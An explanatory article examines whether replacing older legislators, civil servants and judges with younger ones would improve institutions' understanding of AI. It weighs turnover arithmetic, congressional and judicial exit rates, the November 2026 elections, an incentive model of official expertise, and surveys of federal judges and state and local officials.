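# Generational turnover and how legislatures, agencies and courts come to understand AI

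## The claim that institutions must wait for a new generation

Generational turnover is the gradual replacement of an institution's older people by younger ones. Commentators on AI policy often argue that legislatures, agencies and courts handle artificial intelligence badly because their senior people formed their habits long before the technology mattered, and that these institutions will do better once people who grew up with it take over. If that is right, the remedies are age limits, term limits and patience. If it is mostly wrong, governments can get further by teaching the people they already have, hiring specialists or consulting outside experts, and waiting would leave them writing rules for years without that help.

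A legislature can replace a fifth of its members without becoming much younger, though people tend to equate turnover with youth. After the November 2026 midterm elections, 19 of the 100 US senators will not return, according to ABC News' *110 House members and 19 senators will not return to their seats* (2026). Yet the new Senate will be less than a year younger on average than the current one was when it began, according to New York Times figures quoted in Political Wire's *The Senate's Average Age Barely Budges* (2026).

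### Who makes the claim

The best-known American version is a joke by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican and then the senior minority member of the Senate Commerce Committee. He told a Politico event on 15 June 2023 that the median age in the Senate was "about 142" and that "this is not a tech-savvy group". Nextgov's *Congress ‘doesn’t know what the hell it’s doing‘ in AI regulation* took its title from the same answer and gave the true median, just over 65. Cruz wanted lawmakers to move cautiously and listen to experts, as Berg (2023) reported for Politico in *Ted Cruz*, but he did not go on to ask for younger senators.

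By September 2026 the complaint had shifted from officials' age to whether they used AI. Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026), in *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, found more than two dozen members of Congress and governors who said they never or rarely used it. Roger Wicker, 75, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, answered "Heavens no." An anonymous House Democrat thought that anyone overseeing the technology had to use it regularly.

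The political scientist Kevin Munger has made the scholarly case. He uses the phrase "boomer ballast" for the outsized hold that Americans born between 1946 and 1964 have on politics, wealth, housing and the media. In Niskanen Center's *Why the baby boomers rule American politics* (2022), he recounts that he came to the subject through his own surveys. When he asked respondents to open a new browser tab, look something up and come back, older people were much more likely to abandon the survey. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2023) he discussed Congress, where boomers then held two thirds of Senate seats. He said that long experience is valuable, in foreign affairs for example, but that with digital technology reshaping the economy and national defence, the "accumulated wisdom may be out of date".

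Munger (2024) writes more about the internet than about AI, and he does not think generational replacement is enough. In *American Gerontocracy, Explained*, he wrote that the organisations the boomers built "will long outlive them", so younger people will also need the means to build new ones. He acknowledges that nobody can randomise the size of a generation, and he offers his account as an interpretation of many kinds of data rather than as statistical proof of cause.

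The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, calls for a constitutional amendment setting a maximum age for members of Congress, such as 80, in *Age Limits Would Strengthen Congress* (2026). Its reasons are cognitive decline, the age gap between members and the public, and the shortage of openings for new candidates. None of these concerns technical understanding, and the article does not mention AI. Anyone who cites it in an argument about AI has to add the premise that the replacements would understand the technology better. A limit of 80 would affect few members, since 24 of the 535 in Congress are 80 or over. About eight in ten Americans favour age caps, according to Michigan Public's *In a new poll, Americans voice broad bipartisan support for age caps* (2026).

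This claim draws on an older idea about science. The physicist Max Planck wrote in *A Scientific Autobiography* (1949) that a new truth seldom wins by persuading those who reject it. It wins because "its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up" already familiar with it. Historians and sociologists call this Planck's principle, and the popular version is that science advances one funeral at a time. Tests of the principle have had mixed results (Sobchuk and Beheim, *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, 2025).

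Sobchuk and Beheim also distinguish three ways a group's average can change. Newcomers can differ from the people they join, leavers can differ from the people who remain, or the stayers themselves can change. The first two together make up cohort replacement. The third, in an institution whose stayers come to know more, is learning in office. Planck expected change to come through cohort replacement, but his case matches AI only loosely. He was writing about experts who had a rival theory and a reputation tied to it. Most legislators who struggle with AI know little about the subject and have no rival theory to defend, so they can probably learn more easily than committed experts can change their minds.

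### What it means for an institution to understand AI

AI governance competence is an institution's ability to ask the right technical questions about AI, judge the answers, and use them to make sound rules or rulings. For example, a committee drafting a law that requires companies to test their models before release needs people who can ask what such tests can and cannot detect, and judge a company's statement that its model passed. It also has to define the covered models so that a developer cannot avoid the law by splitting one system into two. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* sets a similar standard for policymakers, who should know "which questions to ask, which answers to distrust", and when a claim that sounds neutral has politics behind it.

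The ability to understand AI belongs to the institution. If a committee's members listen to two aides who have plenty of this ability, the committee may have plenty of it too, even though the members themselves have almost none.

Whether legislators use AI tools is weak evidence of their competence on the subject. Frank Pallone, 74, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, told Otterbein and colleagues that he did not think he had ever used AI, and his office later added that nobody has to take heroin to know that the law should control it. Senator Tim Kaine, 68, said he had read a lot about AI and did not need to use it in order to legislate. They have a point, though the heroin comparison supports it less than Pallone seems to think. Regular users learn at first hand that chatbots make things up and how quickly they improve, but not how developers train a model or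 whether a safety test is any good.

AI use also doesn't follow age very closely among the politicians in that article. John Hickenlooper, 74, said he used AI for everything and could not believe that any senator didn't. Bobby Scott, 79, uses it daily. Don Beyer, 76, went back to university for a master's degree in machine learning. Kentucky governor Andy Beshear, 48, barely uses it, and House Speaker Mike Johnson, 54, said in late 2025 that he did not think he had ever used it. Reporters collected these answers in conversation, so they can't be used to estimate a trend, but they do show that age is a poor guide to whether any one official uses AI.

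Competence is also different from agreement with a particular AI policy, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from Congress's lack of understanding. In another 2023 interview, summarised in Akin's *Sen. Ted Cruz (R-TX) Calls for US Leadership on AI* (2023), Cruz used it to argue against making companies seek approval before they release AI products. Wandt (2024), a professor of public policy, quoted Cruz's June remark in the Washington Times in support of leaving AI to markets and individual choice. Moran's *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026) starts from the same lack of understanding but concludes that Congress should hire experts so that it can stop depending on the industry. Landymore's *Aging Congress Is Completely Ill-Equipped to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Cruz, by then chair of the Commerce Committee, endorsed legislation against "catastrophic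 risk" from AI. His position changed over three years in the same seat. It is harder to say whether his understanding also changed, because an observer who infers it from his support for a bill is judging only whether he shares the observer's preferences.

### Other routes to competence

Many people who agree that institutions understand AI poorly don't think they must wait for a new generation. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, told Politico that some colleagues were "still trying to spell AI". He wanted to improve Congress's knowledge, though he did not expect that to happen overnight. In June 2023 Ted Lieu, another California Democrat, said he and his colleagues were "still in learning mode". In 2023 and 2024 the Senate held three closed briefings on AI for all senators and nine sessions called Insight Forums, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted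 as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, which adds that many of the advances covered there are now obsolete. House members of both parties have since met quietly to discuss their concerns. At the gathering described on the website of Rep. Min's office, one member asked about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, and another asked whether the law should ban AI pornography that uses a real person's likeness. These are reasonable questions for a legislature, and members did not need an election before they could ask them. Obsolescence is a real objection to one-off teaching, but it applies just as much to what newcomers learned before taking office.

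Others think members' own knowledge matters fairly little. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Transformer that the House and Senate are by design made up of amateurs from many walks of life, and that the longstanding problem is how to surround them with professionals. Moran's proposal to rebuild the technology office that Congress closed in 1995 reflects this view.

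Institutions can also get expertise from outside. Charities and think tanks pay for technology fellowships, which place technical experts in congressional offices and agencies for a fixed term, and AI companies send people to brief lawmakers for free. But many of those who know most about AI work for firms with a stake in the rules. Samuel Hammond, an economist who runs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, gave Transformer the example of Nvidia, which has many chip experts and a commercial interest in the rules on chip sales.

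The last rival view, that turnover destroys knowledge, is the most awkward for the original claim. Departing members take with them years of experience in passing bills, and their personal staff usually lose their jobs too. Radcliffe and Marriner (2026), in *How “wave babies” took over Congress*, describe the House class that arrives in January 2027 as "unusually green" and expect many of its members not to stay long. James Curry, a political scientist at Notre Dame quoted in Roll Call's *Congress’ wide age gap comes into focus* (2026), notes that some of the more productive recent Congresses were also among the oldest, but cautions that it is hard to link a Congress's effectiveness to its members' ages either way.

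These accounts are compatible. A legislature might lose knowledge with every election and make up for it through staff, or learn a good deal from outsiders and lose that knowledge when a committee chair retires.

### How institutions replace their people

Every two years, American voters elect the whole House and about a third of the Senate. The Brennan Center puts average service at about eight years in the House and eleven in the Senate. Some members stay much longer because, as Curry explained to Roll Call, seniority improves their chances of getting a committee chair or a leadership post. A newcomer who understands AI can therefore vote at once but may wait perhaps a decade to control a committee. The incoming class is large. Radcliffe and Marriner put it at 109 or more in the House, and Green and Hunter (2026), in *Congress gets a historic overhaul from every direction*, describe the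 Senate's as the biggest since 1946.

Members of Congress rarely do the technical work. Personal aides, who often cover several subjects, prepare them for hearings. Committee staff draft and negotiate the bills, and research bodies such as the Congressional Research Service answer questions from both chambers. In parliamentary systems, the executive does more of this work. British ministries prepare most of the bills that Parliament passes, and in the European Union the Commission, with its permanent officials, drafts the laws that the European Parliament and the member states then amend. The average legislator's knowledge of AI probably matters less in those systems than in Washington.

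Agencies renew their staff by hiring. Political appointees at the top of an American agency usually leave when the president does, but career civil servants apply for open-ended posts and may stay for decades. The engineers, statisticians, economists and lawyers among them write the rules, examine what companies submit and inspect products. An agency can become more competent without anyone retiring if it creates ten new posts and fills them well, and it can lose that competence within a year if those ten people leave for industry.

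Courts change most slowly at the top. The president appoints federal judges with the Senate's consent, and they serve for life unless they resign, retire or lose office through impeachment. In contrast, 32 states and the District of Columbia set maximum ages for judges, by the Brennan Center's count, and Australia's federal judges must retire at 70, according to The Contrarian's *Congress needs a succession plan*. Judges in the United Kingdom must retire at 75. Judges rely on the parties for evidence about AI, much of it from expert witnesses the parties pay, and rule on what evidence is admissible and what it means in law.

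Law clerks help American judges with research and drafting. Most are recent law graduates, and many serve for only a year or two, so their turnover is among the fastest in government, while judges' turnover is among the slowest. Clerks give federal courts a steady supply of young staff, but growing up with a technology is not enough to understand it. Clerks trained as lawyers, and few of them could critically examine an expert's account of how a model works.

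### What researchers can measure

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether replacement works. Arithmetic limits how far replacing some members can move a group's average. Surveys and legislative records allow comparisons between older and younger officials. Natural experiments, such as a new retirement law, let scholars compare institutions that had to replace people with similar ones that did not. Economists have tracked judges who took economics courses, and other researchers have run randomised trials in which some officials received training or a briefing and others did not. Institutions also keep records of staffing, hiring, resignations and rulings.

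Almost none of this measures AI governance competence directly. No standard test of it exists, and politicians have little reason to take one whose results might become public. The record is also short. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and Americans have elected only two Congresses since then, the second of which has yet to meet. The subject also changes, so an official who would have passed a test in 2024 might fail with the same answers now. Bills, votes and judgments are public, but they reflect what people want as well as what they know.

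A senator born in 1951 who avoids chatbots in 2026 may do so because of an age effect (people of 75 take up new tools slowly), a cohort effect (people born around 1951 learned to work without computers) or a period effect (in 2026 many people of every age distrust AI). Any two of age, birth year and survey year determine the third, so a single survey cannot separate these explanations. Waiting for a new generation helps if the cause is a cohort effect, but if it is an age effect, today's young officials will be just as slow to take up whatever tools arrive in 2060.

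Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence about how officials come to understand AI, and that evidence is seldom both closely related to AI and well measured. The number of AI bills a legislator has sponsored is relevant, but aides or lobbyists may have written all of them. A study comparing judges' rulings before and after an economics course can isolate the effect of teaching much better, but it doesn't test what judges learn about AI.

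## How far replacing people can change an institution

The arithmetic that limits what replacement can do is simple, and it needs no data on AI.

### The arithmetic of replacement

Suppose that between two dates, such as the opening days of two successive Congresses, a share t of an institution's members leave and the same number of newcomers replace them. Let L be the share of leavers who understood AI on the first date, and N the share of newcomers who understand it on the second. Among the members who stay, the share who understand AI is S₀ on the first date and S₁ on the second.

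On the first date the institution consists of leavers and stayers, so its average competence is tL + (1 − t)S₀. On the second it consists of newcomers and stayers, and the average is tN + (1 − t)S₁. Subtracting the earlier average from the later one gives

change = t(N − L) + (1 − t)(S₁ − S₀)

The part with N and L represents cohort replacement, and the part with S₁ and S₀ represents learning in office. The equation is true by construction, so people can disagree only about the sizes of the terms. Sociologists have long reasoned this way about whole populations. In *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (1965), Norman Ryder called the constant exchange of old members of a society for new ones "demographic metabolism", but he wrote of new cohorts: "They do not cause change; they permit it." In the equation, likewise, turnover does not change competence if N equals L.

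Even if newcomers to a legislature are twice as likely to understand AI as the members they replace, the gain can be no larger than from a fairly modest improvement among the members who stay. Suppose a legislature of 200 replaces 50 members. Of those leaving, 15 (30%) understood AI, and 30 of the newcomers (60%) do, so the legislature gains 15 members who understand AI, or 7.5 percentage points. It would make the same gain if the newcomers knew no more than the members they replaced, but a course raised the share who understand AI among the other 150 by 10 points. These numbers are invented, and how much newcomers know and how much courses teach are empirical questions.

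The lower the turnover, the less the people who stay have to learn to match its effect. If newcomers have a 30-point edge and make up a share t of the institution, stayers must improve by 30 × t/(1 − t) points to contribute as much. In the House, 14% of members were newly elected in November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025), so stayers would need to improve by about 5 points. On a court that replaces 5% of its judges in a year, they would need to improve by less than 2.

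An edge of 30 points is probably too high. The same profile lists 541 members and delegates, of whom ten have worked as engineers and five as software company executives. The House class arriving in January 2027 includes pastors, political strategists, labour organisers, mayors and many state legislators, according to Raw Story's *House poises for 'bold' shakeup* (2026). Past jobs are a rough guide to what people know about AI, but this class doesn't appear to bring in many technologists, and 251 current members have also been state legislators.

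The equation also applies to other kinds of competence, and for some of them the change can be negative. Among this year's departing members, Green and Hunter list Steny Hoyer, Dick Durbin, Mitch McConnell and Nancy Pelosi, who entered Congress between 1981 and 1987. Only 13 of the 32 Republican freshmen that Radcliffe and Marriner counted had ever held elected office, the lowest share for the party since at least 1998. For knowledge of how to pass a bill, N is almost certainly below L. The same election could therefore replace members with people who understand AI slightly better but know much less about legislating.

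It is less certain how much the people who stay in an institution change their views. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020), Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey compared two models of change on 183 attitudes and behaviours, using General Social Survey data from Americans who answered the same questions several times between 2006 and 2014. In one model, people keep updating as new information arrives. In the other, they settle early and their later answers vary around a fixed point. The results were mixed but fitted the settled model better, and most of the apparent change did not last. Lasting change was somewhat more likely among younger people, and on high-profile issues and public behaviours.

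This is the best reason to think S₁ − S₀ might be small. But Kiley and Vaisey studied mostly opinions and habits, and a senator can learn what a safety test measures without changing any opinion. They also found that adults were more likely to change their views on high-profile issues, and AI is one.

### How long replacement takes

If 5% of an institution's members leave every year, and chance alone decides which, the share of original members remaining after n years is 0.95ⁿ. About 90% remain after two years, half after about 13.5 years, and a tenth after 45 years. Some people do stay that long, such as Senator Charles Grassley, who has been on Capitol Hill for almost 52 years, as Roll Call noted in August.

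Actual exit rates are not far from this. Manning and Petersen (2022), in *Leaving Congress*, counted departures from 1989 to 2020. In an average two-year Congress, 12 senators left (two early and ten at the end), or 12% of the chamber, and 68 House members left (nine early and 59 at the end), or nearly 16%. The four presidents from George W. Bush to Joe Biden appointed about 1,100 federal judges in 24 years to some 870 life-tenured posts, which suggests a rough turnover rate of 5% a year. About 6% of full-time permanent federal employees left in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce.

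| Group | Leaving per year | Years until half have gone |
|---|---|---|
| US House | about 8% | 8 |
| US Senate | about 6% | 11 |
| Federal judges | about 5% | 13 |
| Federal civil servants (2023) | about 6% | 11 |

The figure for judges overstates how many leave. Some appointments move a judge from a district court to an appeals court. Many judges who give up a full-time post take "senior status", keeping their office but hearing fewer cases, and senior judges still handle about a fifth of the federal caseload. The civil service figure is for a normal year. In 2025, by the government's count, more than 300,000 people left a federal workforce of about 2.4 million, or roughly one in eight.

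Records of who has stayed provide a check on the congressional rates. An NPR review carried by Michigan Public (2025) found that almost two thirds of the current Senate and 44% of the current House had served since the start of Donald Trump's first term in January 2017. At the 1989–2020 rates, 60% of the Senate and 51% of the House would have remained after the four elections in between, so the Senate has turned over a little more slowly than the formula predicts and the House faster. By Radcliffe and Marriner's count, House elections since 2016 have brought in an average of 81 freshmen, up from 58 between 1998 and 2016. If 81 of the 435 seats change hands each time, 44% of members remain after four elections, the same share NPR found.

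Members don't leave at random. In Radcliffe and Marriner's data, 60% of House freshmen won four elections in a row, but only 37% did among those who had never held office and were first elected in a wave for their party. Some seats therefore change hands repeatedly while others stay with the same person for decades. A wave election can replace many members who arrived in the last one, and those members are not especially old or especially likely to be ignorant of AI.

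Before the 1860s, 40% or more of House members commonly did not seek re-election, compared with an average of about 11.6% since 1900, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Careers* (2025). At 40% every two years, half the members would be gone in under three years, not counting those who lost elections. Average prior service in the House has risen from about three years in the early 1880s to about nine today. Replacing members quickly would make the House more like the old one, where few stayed long enough to become expert in any part of Congress's work.

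### The November 2026 elections

The 2026 elections are a good test because turnover was so high. Published counts of the incoming House class differ, mostly because they were made on different dates and use different definitions. On 12 November Raw Story reported at least 108 new members, and 113 if newcomers kept their leads in five uncalled races. On 18 November Radcliffe and Marriner had at least 109, with two more to come from Louisiana's runoffs on 12 December and three other races unresolved, so their final figure would be between 111 and 114. Green and Hunter's chart of 20 November gives 102. Its House data leave out people returning after a gap in service, which probably explains some of the difference, and a stricter rule about which races to treat as settled may explain the rest. ABC News's figure of 110 is for members who will not return, which can differ slightly from the number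 of new members.

Newcomers will hold between 23% and 26% of the seats on any of these counts. The choice of count matters more for the historical comparison. A class of 102 would be the largest since the 1992 election, which brought in 109, and a class of 113 would be the largest since 1932, which brought in 158.

Green and Hunter give 21 freshman senators, the most since 1946, while CBS News' *Meet the 19 new senators* (2026) gives 19, the most in almost five decades. The larger figure may include senators who were first appointed between elections. Returning former senators can't explain the gap, since CBS includes one in its 19.

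The Senate's average age will hardly fall. The comparison quoted by Political Wire uses current senators' ages when the 119th Congress opened in January 2025, not their ages today. The average then was 63.9, according to the Congressional Research Service, so it will be between 62.9 and 63.9 when the new Senate meets in January 2027. If nobody had left, two years of aging would have raised it to 65.9.

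The same equation applies to age, with S₁ − S₀ equal to exactly two years. With 21 newcomers, the ageing of the 79 stayers adds 0.79 × 2, or about 1.6 years, to the average age. To cancel that, the newcomers must be on average 7.5 years younger than the leavers were in January 2025. To lower the average by a full year, they must be about 12 years younger. A fall of less than a year therefore implies a gap of roughly 7 to 12 years, or 8.5 to 14 if the right number of newcomers is 19. So the new senators are much younger than the people they replace, but most of that difference offsets the two years the stayers have aged.

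Turnover also did little to lower the average age of earlier Congresses. At the start of each of the last four, new senators were on average 5 to 14 years younger than the Senate as a whole, and new House members were 8 to 10 years younger than the House. Yet the Senate's average age stayed between 62.9 and 64.3 throughout, and the House's between 57.6 and 58.4. The next House's average could change a little more because a quarter of its seats are changing hands. If the newcomers average 50, as recent classes roughly have, and the departing members averaged 60 in January 2025, the House will be one year younger on average than it was then.

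New members of an institution do not always belong to a new generation. Timm (2026), in *Gen X and the Senate's Delayed Handoff*, used membership records from 1913 to 2025 to compare generations at the same stage of life. When the middle of the baby boom turned 70, boomers held 61 Senate seats, while earlier generations had held 40 to 48 at that point. Timm attributes the difference less to unusually long careers than to the number of boomers who first entered the Senate late in life.

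The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh, in *Where Does Social Change Come From?* (1992) and earlier papers, developed a way to estimate how much of a social trend comes from replacement. His method fits a line that relates people's survey answers to the year of the survey and their year of birth. The estimate is the birth-year slope multiplied by the change in the group's average year of birth.

Turnover changes the Senate only slightly. The average senator's birth year moves from about 1961 at the start of the last Congress to about 1963 or 1964 at the start of the next. If each later year of birth added one percentage point to the chance that a senator understands AI, a 35-year-old would be 40 points more likely to understand it than a 75-year-old. Even with that large an age effect, one of the largest Senate classes in decades would raise the share of senators who understand AI by only two or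 three points. This estimate considers only birth year, so it would understate the effect of electing a 60-year-old computer scientist.

### Newcomers' knowledge goes stale

The calculation so far assumes that competent people stay competent, but some of what an official knows about AI goes out of date. Facts about what current systems can do, which companies lead and which tests are informative may last a year or two. Other knowledge lasts longer, such as how to tell a test that measures a danger from one that only looks rigorous, or when a company's evidence about its own product needs an independent check. The rate at which competence declines depends on the mix of these two kinds of knowledge, and nobody has measured it for any legislature, agency or court.

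Suppose, for illustration, that each year a fifth of the officials who understand AI fall behind and don't catch up. If 60% of a class are competent when they arrive, 38% are after two years and 30% after a little over three, the same share as among the departing officials in the earlier example. A senator elected in that class would still have almost half of a first term left.

Repeating this over many elections shows where the institution settles if replacement is its only source of knowledge. If 14% of members are replaced every two years and 60% of newcomers are always competent, about 19% of the chamber ends up competent. Raising turnover to 25% lifts that share to 29%. Keeping turnover at 14% but helping the members who stay to keep up, so that only a tenth of them fall behind in two years rather than about a third, raises it more, to 37%. This ranking depends on the invented rates,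 and replacement would look much better if knowledge of AI lasted for decades.

Roll Call points out that some of today's oldest members of Congress were once among its youngest. Ron Wyden of Oregon first won a House seat at 31 and Edward Markey of Massachusetts at 30. Anyone arguing for generational replacement then would have counted them as the solution. Members also don't have to fall behind as they age. Wyden co-wrote the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, and has kept working on technology policy since.

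### Why officials bother to learn

The equation treats turnover and learning as separate quantities, but turnover may affect learning among the people who stay. The political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty give a reason in *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), a mathematical model of how civil servants become experts.

In the model, a legislature wants good policy but can't foresee exactly what any policy will do, while an official who studies the subject can. Studying takes effort, and the knowledge has little value to other employers. Some officials, called slackers, care only about pay and effort. Others, called zealots, also care which policy the government adopts.

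1. A slacker has no reason to study if the salary is the same either way.
2. A zealot will pay the cost of studying if the knowledge makes it possible to steer policy towards a preferred result. That requires discretion, meaning that the legislature leaves the official some room to decide.
3. The legislature knows that a zealot will bend policy towards a personal goal. It grants discretion only if it loses less from that than it would from making the decision in ignorance.
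4. The zealot looks ahead and studies only if discretion is likely to follow, and only if the official expects to be in the post long enough to use it. Protection against dismissal therefore encourages study.

The result is an agency whose experts have strong views. Gailmard and Patty conclude that these incentives are incompatible with "neutral competence", the ideal of an expert civil servant with no policy preferences. To get its staff to understand AI, an agency would have to let them make real decisions about it and accept that those who learned the most would have opinions about how to regulate it.

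A simplified calculation shows how turnover and outdated knowledge together reduce the value to an official of studying AI. Let v be the value of using the knowledge for one year, s the chance that the official is still in the post a year later, and g the share of the knowledge that is still useful after a year. The expected value of studying now is v(1 + sg + (sg)² + …), which equals v/(1 − sg). If the knowledge never expires (g = 1), an official with a 95% chance of staying each year can expect to use it for 20 years and one with a 75% chance for four years, so studying is five times as valuable to the first official.

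If 30% of the knowledge expires every year, the expected use falls to about 3 years for the secure official and 2.1 for the insecure one. Job security still helps, but much less than it does for an expert in a subject like river engineering. Everyone has less incentive to study a fast-moving subject, and officials will keep up only if it is easy. This simplification ignores the fact that officials who stay and already know the basics can refresh them with a fraction of the original effort.

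AI also fits poorly with Gailmard and Patty's assumption that officials' expertise has little value to other employers. Private employers pay well for people who understand machine learning, so an official who learns it may become more likely to leave. The assumption fits better for knowledge of how an agency's own rules apply to AI systems, since few other employers want that knowledge.

Gailmard and Patty wrote about bureaucrats, and their reasoning needs adjusting for legislators and judges. A House freshman who won in a wave year without previous political experience has poor odds of lasting, and the seniority system keeps most freshmen out of the posts with control over legislation, so both conditions for investing in expertise are weak. Federal judges have the most secure jobs in government and wide discretion over their cases, but a judge who sees one dispute about AI every few years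 gains little from studying the subject in advance.

Higher turnover can even reduce the overall gain in competence. In the invented legislature, suppose that newcomers have their 30-point edge and that stayers also learn 10 points. With 25% turnover, the total gain is 15 points. Raising turnover to 40% adds 4.5 points from replacement. But if members who expect shorter careers learn less, and the stayers' gain falls below 5 points, the total gain is smaller than it was with 25% turnover.

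## Surveys and legislative records on age and AI knowledge

How much turnover can improve an institution's understanding of AI depends on how many of the officials who leave, join and stay understand it, and nobody has counted them in any legislature, agency or court. The closest substitutes are surveys of officials and records of the bills they sponsor and pass. Finding out whether younger officials understand AI better would require each official's age and a good measure of their knowledge, and none of the main studies reports both.

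AI use, self-rated knowledge and tested knowledge are separate measures. Researchers have asked officials about their use of AI and how informed they feel, but have rarely tested what they know.

### Federal judges

The most carefully designed of these surveys covers American judges. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) listed 1,738 active federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges and drew 502 at random, about 29% of each type. The survey ran by email from 2 to 19 December 2025, and 112 judges (22.3%) replied. Linna said in Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* that, as far as the team knew, nobody had surveyed a random sample of federal judges about AI before. Without random selection, a survey mostly reaches people who already care about the subject.

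Among the 112 judges, 38.4% had never used any of twelve listed AI tools in their work, and 22.4% used at least one of them daily or weekly. The rest used them monthly or rarely. More judges had tried the AI research tool in Westlaw, a legal database they already knew, than had tried ChatGPT (38.4% versus 28.6%).

Even reported AI use depends on how the question is worded. Later in the same questionnaire, Jaitley and colleagues asked which tasks judges used AI for, and 51% ticked "I don't use AI in my work". Fifteen of these judges had just reported using one of the listed tools, three of them every week. Some probably think of Westlaw's AI as ordinary legal research, and one judge pointed out that the answer depended on whether text prediction counted. If judges contradict themselves this much within five minutes, a ten-point gap between older and younger officials in another survey could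 come from how each group understands the word "AI".

Not using AI doesn't always show ignorance of it either. One judge reported using ChatGPT "to understand the technology" but never for work. Another avoids AI partly because a colleague had it summarise a transcript and it made up a witness, a kind of error that a trusting daily user may not know about.

Court administrators could have trained judges of any age, but most of the 108 judges who answered this question did not recall an offer of AI training. Of those who answered, 45.5% said that the court administration had provided none, and 15.7% were not sure. Three in four of those who did recall an offer attended, which is 31 judges, or 29% of those who answered. Judges who reply to a survey about AI may be more interested in training than those who ignore it, but the high attendance is still some evidence that judges go without training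 more because courts don't offer it than because they lack interest.

The results also vary by type of judge. The six appeals judges who replied are too few to include.

| Type of judge | Replies | Never use listed AI tools at work | Attended AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 31 | 35.5% | 36.7% |
| Magistrate | 32 | 37.5% | 40.0% |
| District | 43 | 46.5% | 16.7% |

District judges have life tenure, while bankruptcy and magistrate judges serve renewable terms of 14 and 8 years. By Gailmard and Patty's reasoning, people in secure jobs have more reason to acquire expertise. But district judges used AI less, and only 7 of 42 had attended training, compared with 23 of the 60 judges in the other two groups. With so few replies, the 11-point gap in use between district and bankruptcy judges could easily be chance. The gap in training is harder to attribute to chance, but only 12 of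 the 42 district judges recalled being offered any, so the courts may have offered them less.

The questionnaire, which Jaitley and colleagues published in full, has no question about judges' age or length of service. The researchers could in principle have looked up the ages of district and appeals judges, because the official directory they took those names from gives years of birth, though they had promised judges confidentiality.

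Breaking the results down by age would not have settled much, because with the 112 judges split into an older and a younger half, any gap in use of less than about 18 points could have been chance. Non-response is a bigger worry. If the judges who didn't reply were 20 points more likely never to use AI than those who did, the true share of non-users would be about 54% rather than 38%. The survey could also have overstated non-use, if judges who use AI preferred not to say so.

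Several judges gave reasons to doubt that younger people will do better, and one feared that AI was already weakening the undergraduates who will be law clerks in 2030.

### State legislators and local officials

In December 2021, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators a survey for *How New Issues Become Polarized*, and 129 offices in 44 states took part, a response rate of about 2%. They asked respondents their age, how much they had heard about AI, how involved they had been in AI policy and how long they had served. The age brackets, such as 41–56 and 57–75, match the usual definitions of Generation X and the baby boomers in 2021, so they could have compared generations. They broke the results down by party instead, because they wanted to explain how AI becomes a partisan issue.

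A comparison of generations would have been unreliable anyway. Staff could answer for their office, so a 28-year-old respondent might be an aide to a 70-year-old legislator. Dividing the 129 replies among five age brackets would also have left some brackets nearly empty. And the survey took place a year before ChatGPT came out, when most legislators had little reason to think about AI.

Nearly two thirds of respondents (65%) wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. But Republicans were about 31 points less likely than Democrats to support increasing the government's capacity and expertise in AI. In some states, then, party may matter more than age in deciding whether the government hires specialists at all. Both parties ranked academics second on average among seven groups that policymakers should listen to on the ethical and social side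 of AI.

For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. Across the two waves, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed. 57% thought their local government was unlikely to have to make such decisions in the next few years, so they had little reason to study the subject.

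Officials' ratings of their own knowledge can be too high or too low. An official who has read one enthusiastic article may feel ready to decide, while another who has worked through a technical report may feel less sure, having learned mainly how much is uncertain. A course that taught officials a great deal could lower their confidence. The 52% figure is better evidence that local officials would welcome help than of how much they know.

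Opinion among local officials also changed quickly between the two waves, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

Replacement cannot explain changes of that size. Even if a quarter of local officials had left within the year, the newcomers would have had to be 72 points more favourable to regulation than the leavers to raise support by 18 points. Some of the rise may come from differences between the two samples, but with about 500 officials in each, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Most of the rise must have come from people already in office changing their minds. This fits Kiley and Vaisey's finding on high-profile issues. However, officials can change an opinion more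 easily than they can learn how a safety test works.

### Why one survey cannot separate age from generation

In early 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 58% of American adults under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 10% of those aged 65 and over. In another Pew survey that June, 62% of adults under 30 said they had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. The age gap was narrower for awareness than for use, and a test of how AI works might show a narrower or wider one. Politicians also differ from other people their age, since most have more education and many have staff who brief them.

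These gaps could be age effects or cohort effects, and simple algebra shows why survey scores alone cannot settle which. Suppose that a person's score K on some test of AI knowledge depends in the simplest possible way on age A, birth year C and survey year P:

K = αA + γC + πP

Here α is the effect of being a year older, γ the effect of being born a year later, and π the effect of the calendar moving on by a year. Because A + C always equals P, adding k(A + C − P) changes nothing, which means that

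K = (α + k)A + (γ + k)C + (π − k)P

fits the data exactly as well for every value of k. A researcher can run the survey every year for a century and still be unable to tell from the scores alone which value is right.

A single survey cannot separate age effects from cohort effects, because P is fixed and the survey measures only γ − α, the average difference between people born a year apart. Suppose this difference is one point and there is no period effect. If the difference is a pure cohort effect (γ = 1, α = 0), a legislature with the same mix of ages will score 20 points higher in 20 years. If it is a pure age effect (γ = 0, α = −1), the legislature's score will not change. An even split between the two would give a gain of 10 points.

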